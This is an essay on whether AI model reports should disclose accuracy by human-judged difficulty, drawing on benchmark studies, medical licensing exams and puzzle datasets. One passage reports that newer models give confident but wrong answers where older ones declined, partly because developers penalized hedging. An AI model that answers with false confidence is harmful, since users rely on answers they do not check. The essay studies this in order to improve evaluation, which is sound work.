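# Should model reports disclose accuracy broken down by human-judged difficulty?

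## What an average score hides and what a difficulty breakdown would show

In a model report, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the model and gives its test results. Developers also call these reports by other names, such as "model card" and "system card". Many of the results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that different models attempt so that readers can compare them. Each benchmark usually gets one line. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the standard format for listing only the model, the benchmark name and the score.

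An average score of 90% doesn't show which questions the model got wrong. They might be problems most specialists can't solve or tasks almost anyone can do. Under the proposal, developers would report the average alongside separate accuracy figures for tasks people find easy, moderately difficult and hard.

### How answers become one number

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, describes the procedure that most of the field follows. An evaluator gives the model a set of items, each a single question or task, and scores each answer, most simply as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator then averages the scores. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 items right has an accuracy of 90%.

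An average score depends on which items the test's makers included and how many of each kind. In BIG-bench, a language-model benchmark of more than 200 tasks, a task about understanding sports counts as much toward the overall score as one about causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also show that an average can hide large differences between groups. A system that classified faces as male or female had an accuracy of 90%, yet it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. On a test with only light-skinned faces, the same system would have scored far higher without having improved.

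Difficulty can have the same effect. Suppose we test two models on 1,000 items, grouped by difficulty into three strata.

| Stratum | Items | Model A accuracy | Model A errors | Model B accuracy | Model B errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 600 | 99% | 6 | 92% | 48 |
| Medium | 300 | 90% | 30 | 90% | 30 |
| Hard | 100 | 36% | 64 | 78% | 22 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 90% | 100 |

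The first three rows give each model's stratified accuracy, meaning its share of correct answers within each stratum. The overall score is the average of those accuracies, weighted by each stratum's share of the test. For A that is 0.6 × 99 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 36 = 90, and for B it is 0.6 × 92 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 78 = 90. Each model makes 100 errors, but A makes 6 of them on easy items and B makes 48.

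Which model is better depends on the work, so the average score is not enough to choose between them. A company whose tasks resemble the easy items would want A, which gets about one in a hundred of those wrong, compared with eight in a hundred for B. A research group with problems like the hard ones would want B, since A fails nearly two-thirds of those.

The ranking of two models by average score can reverse when the mix of difficulties changes, even if the models stay the same. On a test with 800 easy, 150 medium and 50 hard items, model A would score 94.5% and model B 91%. With 200 easy, 300 medium and 500 hard, A would score 64.8% and B 84.4%.

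The example assumes that models with the same average can fail at different difficulty levels. If every model that scored 90% had A's profile, a reader could work out the rows from the average, and the report wouldn't need to print them. A table with the same figure in every row would still be informative, because a third model with 90% in each stratum would make 60 errors on easy items, more than either A or B.

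Researchers sometimes publish such a breakdown. *FBHM* (2026) studies how well vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, detect hateful memes. It splits one set of results by how hard people rated each item. The model was right on 60.3% of the 141 easy items, 47.6% of the 21 medium ones and 13.2% of the 38 hard ones, or 100 of the 200 items overall. Accuracy falls steeply from easy to hard, so human ratings predict this model's failures fairly well. However, 56 of the 100 errors were on items rated easy, because there were so many of them.

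The same table shows that splitting a test by difficulty can quickly leave too few items in a group for a precise score. *FBHM* gives each score a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with that score given the number of items tested. The interval is 52.0% to 68.0% for the easy items and 5.8% to 27.3% for the hard ones, so those two scores clearly differ. For the 21 medium items, it is 28.3% to 67.6%, which is too wide to tell medium from easy.

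### Three meanings of "difficult"

"Easy" can mean at least three things in such a table. Judged difficulty is how hard people say an item is, or expect it to be. Observed difficulty is how often people who attempt the item fail it. Model difficulty is how often AI models fail it. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) similarly distinguishes human measures from model measures, and also distinguishes difficulty that depends on the task from difficulty that lies in the text itself.

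An item's judged difficulty, observed human difficulty and model difficulty can differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of elementary tasks from Google researchers, included among its candidate prompts one that asks for the capital letters in a sentence. Its judged difficulty was low, since every candidate had to pass a review for simplicity and reviewers had to agree that a person could solve it with common sense or perception alone. But when four people tried it with pen and paper, without copy-and-paste or a character counter, three of them left out a letter or added one, so its observed difficulty was 75%. Candidates were kept only if at least one of five models got them wrong at least once in four tries, which puts the item's model difficulty on that panel at one failure in twenty attempts or more. That is a very wide range, and four people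 are too few to estimate the human failure rate precisely. Still, a breakdown based on how easy the item looks would put it in a different row from one based on the four people's answers.

The gap between people's and models' performance on an item can also be far larger. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found the word "loll" 83.4% of the time, but models missed it 98.3% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several providers get it wrong.

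Models can also solve items that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped its items by how many of three human judgments were correct. Models generally did better on items that more of the humans had got right. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. The researchers reviewed those items by hand and found no single cause for the difference.

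In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) compared the results of students and models on the same exam questions. Of the 3,227 text-only items in the first examination, 128 were answered correctly by 30% of students or fewer, and 93 were answered incorrectly by at least two of the leading models. Only 12 items were in both groups.

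A model report therefore needs to define its row labels before the numbers mean much. Sorting by model difficulty is partly circular. If a stratum consists of the items that leading models got wrong, those models will do badly on it by construction, as Cirkel and colleagues acknowledge about their own subset of model-hard questions. Judged and observed difficulty avoid this problem because both come from people, but the capital-letters item shows that one can't simply replace the other.

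### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of breaking down results predates the current generation of models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- to two-page record of its intended use, test data and results. The results should be "disaggregated", or broken down by relevant factors, including groups of people, the instruments that captured the input (such as a camera) and the environment in which the system runs. One of the paper's two worked examples breaks down a smile detector's error rates by age and gender, and shows that the detector wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than other groups.

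Difficulty is not on that list. The closest advice is that test data should include "challenging cases", for example by testing a system built for one workplace on children, the elderly and others outside its usual population. Those cases are hard for the model because they differ from its training data, whether or not a person would find them hard.

Difficulty could be included in a model card, which is meant to list the foreseeable factors with which performance may vary. But most of the paper's argument is about fairness. It cites car crash tests, which for a long time used no dummies with typically female proportions, and the 1998 US rule that clinical trials must give results by age, race and gender. A gap between two groups of people may mean that the system treats one of them unfairly, whereas people expect a model to do worse on hard items and wouldn't ask a developer to close that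 gap. The case for a difficulty breakdown therefore has to rest mainly on whether it helps people predict where a model will fail.

Burnell and colleagues' first complaint about averages is that they make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. They recommend breakdowns by "features of the problem space", meaning any property of the items that researchers have found, or have reason to suspect, affects performance. They don't name difficulty as such a feature either, but two of their examples involve something close to it. In one, systems did much worse on spatial puzzles about the concept of a boundary than on puzzles about top and bottom, which is a finding about model difficulty. In the other, an AI system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six had caught. In the terms used above, those cases had low observed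 difficulty, at least for radiologists.

The second complaint in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* concerns item-level results, meaning the model's score on each test item. The paper cites an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully report their evaluation results. It calls for developers and researchers to publish these scores, along with information about each item. Outsiders could then build the same table themselves by collecting difficulty ratings and sorting the items, provided they can also get the questions. In a summary with the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Burnell (2023) recommends that regulators and industry organisations set policies on sharing results.

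Later work addresses difficulty more directly but does not make this exact proposal. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, three of whom had signed the *Science* article, measured how hard people expect items to be, but they asked for more such data to train models with. Cirkel and colleagues write that aggregate accuracy is no longer sufficient for judging the leading models and call for "difficulty-enriched" medical benchmarks. They are addressing the people who build tests, and they use observed and model difficulty. Kelly and colleagues, including Burnell, want evaluations that measure how consistently models succeed at elementary tasks. They propose a separate test made up only of such tasks, which amounts to publishing only the "easy" row of a difficulty breakdown. Recent work on reporting formats has other priorities.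 *EvalCards* (2025) faults model cards for not prescribing how to link each capability to its benchmark, prompts and metrics. Reuel and colleagues want scores traceable to parts of a benchmark, such as the algebra section of a mathematics test, and mention only in passing that these parts differ in difficulty.

None of these works recommends that developers report accuracy by human-judged difficulty. That proposal is an inference that combines Mitchell and colleagues' rule that results should come with a breakdown, Burnell and colleagues' aim of predicting failures, and Zhou and colleagues' choice to sort by human expectations. Someone could accept all three ideas and still doubt that they should be combined.

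The case for disclosing a difficulty breakdown depends first on whether the breakdown is informative. *FBHM* found that accuracy fell steeply from easy to hard items. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. The study treats this as evidence against the labels, not as a finding about the models. A buyer who saw a table built on such labels could not tell from it that the labels were in doubt.

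The second question is whether developers can produce the breakdown well without too much work. Burnell and colleagues warn that annotating every item can take a lot of labour, and that dividing the data into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely. They recommend that researchers choose the important features in advance where possible and include a large and varied range of items, which adds to the labour.

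The third question is whether anyone would act on the breakdown. Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to be read by policymakers and by organisations considering adopting a model, and they conceded that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. In the two-model example, the table is worth producing if a buyer with routine work picks A because B got 48 easy items wrong, or if a regulator asks B's developer about those errors.

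## Why errors on easy tasks matter to the people who use models

In the two-model example, a buyer with routine work picks model A because it makes fewer errors on easy items. The main argument for disclosure covers buyers with mixed work too. An error on an easy item may do more harm than an error on a hard one, because people are less prepared for it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People give a model the tasks they expect it to get right.
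2. They base that expectation partly on how hard the task looks to them.
3. They check an answer less closely when they expect it to be right.
4. An error on an easy-looking task therefore reaches someone who didn't expect it and will probably miss it.

A lot depends on the third step. Suppose a user catches 10% of a model's errors on easy items, 50% on medium items and 90% on hard items. Of the 100 errors each model made in the example, about 27 of A's and about 60 of B's would get past this user. If the user caught half the errors at every difficulty level, 50 would get past from each model, regardless of their difficulty.

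The argument also depends on models still failing on easy items. Models clearly did in 2023, but this is harder to establish for models from late 2026.

### What people expect a model to get right

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

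For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change minds. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well from the text of two questions whether people would revise. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. The predicted chance of a revision was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

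Difficulty seems to affect how people revise their views of what a model can do. In one example, people who saw a model get a basic question about colour right were unlikely to change their view of whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but those who saw it get the colour question wrong were more likely to. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a harder one too, but they warn that this explanation doesn't hold for every pair of questions.

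That expectation is reasonable for people, who usually learn easy things first, but it can be wrong for models. Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can then serve its users worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn earlier. The second model can do everything the first can, so it scores at least as well on any fixed test. But a user who concludes that it is good at mathematics will give it all three kinds of question, and if there are equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who correctly sees that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers.

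The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models. They used the trained predictor to estimate *b*, the probability people would assign to a model answering a question correctly, and compared those estimates with the model's actual answers. The score for one question is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much people's distrust of a wrong answer counts. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 1 means a threshold of 50% and an α of 99 means a threshold of 99%.

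With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, and the small model Alpaca 7B scored highest, with 0.392. GPT-4 was therefore the most useful model for someone who could tolerate mistakes, but also the most likely to give a cautious user false confidence. This reversal is suggestive at best, because the gap at the 99% threshold is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated expectations, and all eight models are now old.

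None of this separates difficulty from other things that make two questions seem related. An experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) comes closer. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), they found that people project human difficulty onto language models even though it doesn't apply to them, which is almost exactly the second step of the argument. The paper also mentions an experiment in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. Their predictions were good for people but poor for language models.

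People also give models a lot of easy work, including work they say they would do themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people expected to use AI with how often they did, on easy and difficult versions of twelve tasks. The two rates differed significantly for eight of the easy versions and three of the difficult ones. For most of the easy versions, people used AI more than they had predicted. Almost nobody said they would use it to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. So developers can't assume that users bring only hard problems, and even a low error rate on easy tasks could produce many errors.

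In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool that made errors on either easy or hard tasks. The researchers expected lower bids for the tool that failed on easy tasks, because people would find it less predictable. They concluded instead that humanlike errors may change what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay for it. Difficulty mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

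This could mean that most people don't much mind where a tool's errors fall. But the researchers also think participants could see both patterns of error about equally clearly, and someone who knows that a tool fails on easy tasks can work around it. If so, the harm comes from not knowing where the errors are, which a difficulty breakdown would address. Buyers normally see only benchmark averages, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on tasks nobody has tested.

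### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence that models fail on easy items comes from a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which opens with the example of addition. Early language models failed at additions as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. A few generations later, models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, and people began to use them as calculators. A user might then find that the model got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. The later models made far fewer errors than the early ones, but they were more likely to mislead users, who had begun to rely on them for arithmetic.

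The study tested 32 models on items from five benchmarks. Ten models came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Measure of difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
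| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human difficulty ratings |
| Transforms | Extract, reorder or reformat information in a text | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change needed |

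The researchers gave the models each item in 15 phrasings, taken from or inspired by real sources such as textbooks and exams. They collected about 4.2 million responses and sorted them by computer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. A response was avoidant if the model declined to answer or produced text that wasn't an answer.

In a first human study, the researchers asked online participants to judge how hard items were and to try solving some. They then chose the difficulty measures that best matched those judgments and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. These scores reflect judged difficulty rather than actual failure rates. For every benchmark except science, a formula scored each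 item, and the researchers used the human judgments to choose and calibrate that formula.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose. The correlation was high for every family and benchmark except BLOOM on addition, so a person's sense of what is hard was a useful guide to where these models would fail. (Newer models may behave differently, since few of the German medical exam questions that the leading ones missed were also hard for students.)

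The researchers also looked for a safe operating region, meaning a range of difficulty in which a model almost never errs or people reliably catch its errors. No model family had such a region across the benchmarks. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest items right, with science scores adjusted for guessing. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on science, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

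Progress from one model to the next came mostly on harder items. GPT-4, for example, improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy items. Zhou and colleagues describe this in terms of difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the items people find hard. A model with perfect concordance gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. The models with extra training were more accurate than the raw ones but less concordant. An average score would have shown the gain in accuracy but not the loss in concordance.

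The newer models also gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided answering. Raw models often produced output that nobody could take for an answer, while later models gave plausible but wrong answers, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. The paper suggests that developers caused some of this by penalizing answers that hedge or sound uncertain. A table that gives only accuracy would not show the shift from avoidance to wrong answers because it counts both as failures, although users can see a refusal and may not notice an error.

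Prompt phrasing still affected the newer models, though less than the raw ones. Some phrasings did better than average on hard items but worse than average on easy ones. A user who settles on a phrasing because it solved a hard problem could therefore get more errors on easy ones.

The second human study tested how well people check a model's answers. Participants marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The error to worry about is marking a wrong answer as correct. Participants did this rarely enough to create a safe range of difficulty only in addition, where the range covered just the easy problems, and in anagrams, where it was wider. On hard items, people often accepted wrong answers even though they could recognize that the items were hard.

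So these participants were very different from the user in the calculation above, who catches 90% of errors on hard items. The anagram results also suggest that how easily people can check an answer matters more than how hard the item is to solve. Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" is very hard, but checking the answer "acknowledgements" only requires comparing letters. If people miss errors at every level of difficulty, the claim that they are especially likely to miss errors on easy items is weaker than it first seems.

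But the study doesn't refute that claim either. The researchers asked participants to check, so the study measured how well people check when they try. Outside a study, people choose whether to check, and it would be surprising if they put as much effort into checking the day of the week as the answer to a graduate chemistry question. The third step concerns that difference in effort, which the study didn't measure.

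In their methods section, Zhou and colleagues come close to proposing that model reports disclose accuracy by human-judged difficulty. They ask researchers, though not developers, to assess any existing or future language model with six indicators, including two versions of difficulty concordance, and to publish a detailed breakdown alongside them, like the paper's own breakdown by difficulty.

The paper lists several limits. Most participants weren't experts, which raised the difficulty scores on some benchmarks because the general public can't answer many of the questions. The researchers didn't know how often real users write the phrasings they tested. They also left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and these are now the kind of model that matters most.

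Outside experts raised similar points in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia noted that anagrams, addition and geography questions are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use models for them. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that the journal received the paper in June 2023. He tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and found that it did much better than GPT-4.

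Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues spot-checked four models that the paper had not covered, including o1-preview. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Two OpenAI reasoning models also spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds on very hard tasks before giving wrong answers. These results are compatible with Haya Coll's, because a model can improve a great deal and still occasionally make an absurd mistake. The researchers call their examples anecdotal, and chosen examples can show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

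### Current models on elementary tasks

In *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with one "seed" question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic.

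On a single attempt, the top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. The exam's main score gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. All five leaders scored 100% on a lenient version, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

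The strict score also shows how the errors are distributed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, Astra would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its strict score was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families that it gets wrong fairly often.

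A user would want to know which families those are, and difficulty may not be the best way to describe them. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, splits the errors further, with 31% coming from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so their share of the errors is higher than their share of the test. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A warning that a model miscounts objects in pictures would be more useful to most people than its overall error rate on easy items, although a report could give both.

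Consistency matters most when nobody checks the individual answers. Rojas notes that a model with a small error rate on each step can fail most multi-step tasks. If an AI agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fail a task that needs 23 correct steps in a row slightly more than half the time. The person who set the task may have judged every step too simple to supervise.

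The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people on these tasks. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored higher, although their figures also include the variants. We can't tell from single attempts how many people would get 16 out of 16.

Still, the argument for disclosure is about errors that users don't expect, and a user who would forgive a colleague for miscounting coffee mugs may be astonished when a model does it. One of Kelly and colleagues' selection criteria, "Shock Value", required that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd given what else the model can do. This criterion is arguably more relevant to the argument than any measure of difficulty, since the usual measures reflect what people expect of other people rather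 than of a model.

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 everyday easy questions would pass this filter. A model that gets 3% of attempts wrong on those 100, and none wrong on the rest, has an error rate of only 0.03% on the full set. The true rate could be higher than in this example, because the filter can exclude questions that all five earlier models got right but a newer model would get wrong.

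A buyer can't use *Humanity's First Exam* to estimate how often a model will fail on routine work. A better estimate would come from accuracy on the easy questions in a benchmark that wasn't filtered to keep questions that models fail, provided there were enough easy questions. A model can answer every question in a small sample correctly and still have an error rate well above zero.

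## Checking whether human difficulty predicts the errors of current models

Germany's medical licensing examinations come close to a benchmark of that kind. Examiners wrote the questions to test medical students, not to expose models' weaknesses, and thousands of students answered each one, so there is a record of how hard each question is for people. The exams also allow a direct test of the main objection to a difficulty breakdown, that models no longer fail on the same questions as people. If that is right, a model's error rate would be about the same on easy, medium and hard questions, and the breakdown would add little to the average.

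### Medical questions that students and models miss

The institute that sets the exams gave Cirkel and colleagues 7,485 items from 24 examinations held between 2019 and 2024, with results from 119,878 sittings. About 5,000 students answered each item, so chance barely affects the observed difficulty. Students sit the first examination after their second year and the second after their fifth, and every item has five possible answers. In February and March 2026 the researchers ran 13 models on the text-only items, with one attempt per item and no web search or other tools.

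The questions circulate mainly through paid exam-preparation services, which makes it less likely that the models saw them in training. The researchers checked this with three models whose training data ended between the two exam rounds of 2024, and found no significant drop in accuracy on the later round.

Across text-only items, the share of students who got an item wrong correlated weakly with the share of models that did. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.32 for the 3,227 items of the first examination and 0.33 for the 3,244 of the second. Both confidence intervals are narrow and well above zero, so the link is real. Ties probably weaken it, because the models answer most items correctly and a ranking can't order items that no model misses.

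Error counts make it easier to see what this means for a user. The first examination has 128 text items that at most 30% of students got right. Students averaged 22% on them, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing, while leading models scored between 97% and 99%. The second examination has 197 such items. The counts below follow from the accuracies Cirkel and colleagues report.

| Model | First exam: students' 128 hardest | First exam: other 3,099 | Second exam: students' 197 hardest | Second exam: other 3,047 |
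| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 error (0.8%) | 15 (0.5%) | 8 (4.1%) | 56 (1.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (1.6%) | 10 (0.3%) | 4 (2.0%) | 33 (1.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 (3.1%) | 20 (0.6%) | 8 (4.1%) | 52 (1.7%) |
| GLM-5 | 4 (3.1%) | 25 (0.8%) | 14 (7.1%) | 102 (3.3%) |

In all eight comparisons, the model's error rate was higher on the students' hardest items than on the rest. In the second examination it was about twice as high. In the first, the counts are so small that one or two more or fewer errors would change the ratios a lot. Most of the errors still fell outside the hardest group, including 15 of GPT-5.4's 16 in the first examination, largely because that group contains only 4% of the items.

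So the objection is partly right. These models still fail more often on questions that students tend to get wrong, but most of their errors are outside the set of questions students find hardest.

Cirkel and colleagues separated only the hardest items, so their results don't give the figure most important to the case for disclosure, the error rate on questions that almost every student gets right. That rate can't be very high on the first examination, where GPT-5.4 made 15 errors outside the hardest group. Even if all 15 were among the 1,000 easiest items, the model would have got 1.5% of those wrong.

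The study also started from model errors, looking at the 93 items in the first examination that at least two of ten leading models missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these, with 89%, though that score is partly circular because the items were selected by model failure. The students' average, which doesn't have this problem, was 56%, compared with 71% on all the text items. The questions that leading models miss are therefore harder than usual for students too, though more than half of students still get a typical one right.

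The two groups share only 12 items, but that is more than the about four we would expect if human and model difficulty were unrelated (128 × 93 / 3,227). Of the students' hardest items, 9% were also hard for models, compared with 3% of the others. In the second examination, the figures were 20% and 9%.

To find out how the two kinds of item differ, the researchers picked the ten clearest cases of each kind and asked five of the models to describe them, without revealing how they had chosen them. The descriptions for the second examination broadly agreed that the items models missed and students could handle involved choosing the right next step in a clinical situation, sometimes with a legal or administrative side, while the items students missed and models got right involved specific patterns, tests or standard treatments. This is only a hint, since it rests on a few items and on descriptions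 by models. The researchers also didn't say in the exam prompt that the questions came from a German licensing exam, so the models may have lacked context for questions about German rules.

With so few errors left, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. Students can challenge a question after the exam, and expert committees had withdrawn 195 of the original 7,680 items (2.5%). If another 0.2% of the first examination's text items have a wrong key that nobody noticed, that would be about six items, half as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12 errors.

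*The Shared Word* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It rechecked every answer first marked wrong for a few of the solvers. Three of GPT-5.6 Sol's 28 apparent errors fitted all the clues and should have counted as right, compared with one of 79 for a human solver and none of 188 for a weak Dutch model. As a solver improves, faulty keys can make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and a breakdown by difficulty may then show where the test is wrong rather than where the model is. The medical questions that students found hardest seem mostly free of this problem, since the leading models' answers matched the key on nearly all of them and would usually differ from a wrong key.

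### Four benchmarks with difficulty levels

Few benchmarks come with records from thousands of students. Their difficulty levels, if they have any, are usually assigned by someone or based on a handful of people trying the items. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic, including grammar, spelling and reading comprehension. Three raters gave each question a difficulty level from 1 to 3, and the majority decided. The table compares its results with those of three studies that used other kinds of difficulty level.

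| Study | Source of the levels | Items, easiest level first | Accuracy, easiest level first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Shared Word* | How many of three people solved the item | 57, 53, 47, 43 | 95%, 93%, 90%, 73% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| *FBHM* | One rater | 141, 21, 38 | 60%, 48%, 13% (one model) |
| Zbib and colleagues | Majority of three raters | 50, 74, 26 | 58%, 50%, 54% (median of 35 models) |
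| *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* | Number of reasoning steps | 160, 182, 64 | Fell steadily for 3 of 12 models |

The Dutch puzzles are the clearest evidence that human difficulty still predicts a recent model's errors. Sol's error rate was 5% on puzzles that all three people solved and 27.5% on those that none of them solved. About half of its errors were on the hardest 43 puzzles, about a fifth of the test. Sol still solved most of those 43, so a model can be much better than people at hard items and still have its highest error rate on them.

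One likely reason is that the same things make a puzzle hard for people and for models. Puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both. The real contrast may be sharper than the one in the table, because three attempts measure difficulty only roughly. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance that three of them will all miss it, so the hardest row contains some puzzles of medium difficulty.

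The steep fall in accuracy in *FBHM* is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sampled 100 memes that the model had classified correctly and 100 that it had not, which fixed its average accuracy at 50%. On the full test set, the model was right 78% of the time. If the sampled successes and failures are typical, its accuracy would be nearer 85% on easy memes, 77% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, which is still a steep fall. But a single researcher rated the difficulty, on a form that first asked what had driven the model's prediction and how serious any error was. Someone who already knows that the model got a meme wrong may be more inclined to call it hard.

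Accuracy on the Arabic questions neither falls nor rises clearly with difficulty. With 26 hard questions, each one is worth almost four percentage points, so the medians for medium and hard questions differ by about one question. The top models' accuracy did fall, from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones. Many of the others were small models that scored below 50% overall, and a model that often guesses will have fairly similar accuracy at every level, whatever the labels are. Zbib and colleagues also had non-expert native speakers review the draft questions and kept only those that this group found challenging enough, so the "easy" questions may not be very easy.

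On the Indian financial questions, accuracy fell steadily as the labelled difficulty rose for three of the twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B. That is close to the two we would expect if the labels were unrelated to accuracy, since three figures in random order fall steadily about one time in six. One of the three results is also doubtful, because *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall, from 83% to 69%, to strict scoring that compared each answer with a reference text. The model scored 76% overall under that rule, but another model that judged the content of its answers accepted 95% of them.

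LLaMA-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with 79% accuracy on easy items, 85% on medium and 91% on hard. The study suggests that the hard questions, which draw on several regulations, tend to state their cues explicitly, while many medium ones depend on a single qualifying clause. The labels may be wrong, since that clause could make the medium questions harder for people too. But if people still struggle more with the long chains of amendments in the hard questions, the labels are right and the model differs from people in which questions are harder for it.

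### Difficulty calculated from thousands of models

A much larger comparison seems to favour the view that models differ from people. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They calculated how difficult each item was for the models using item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together, and compared the results with measures that researchers often use for human difficulty.

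Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in a set of school mathematics problems. But the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems, and answer length had one of −0.28 in a broad test of academic knowledge. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

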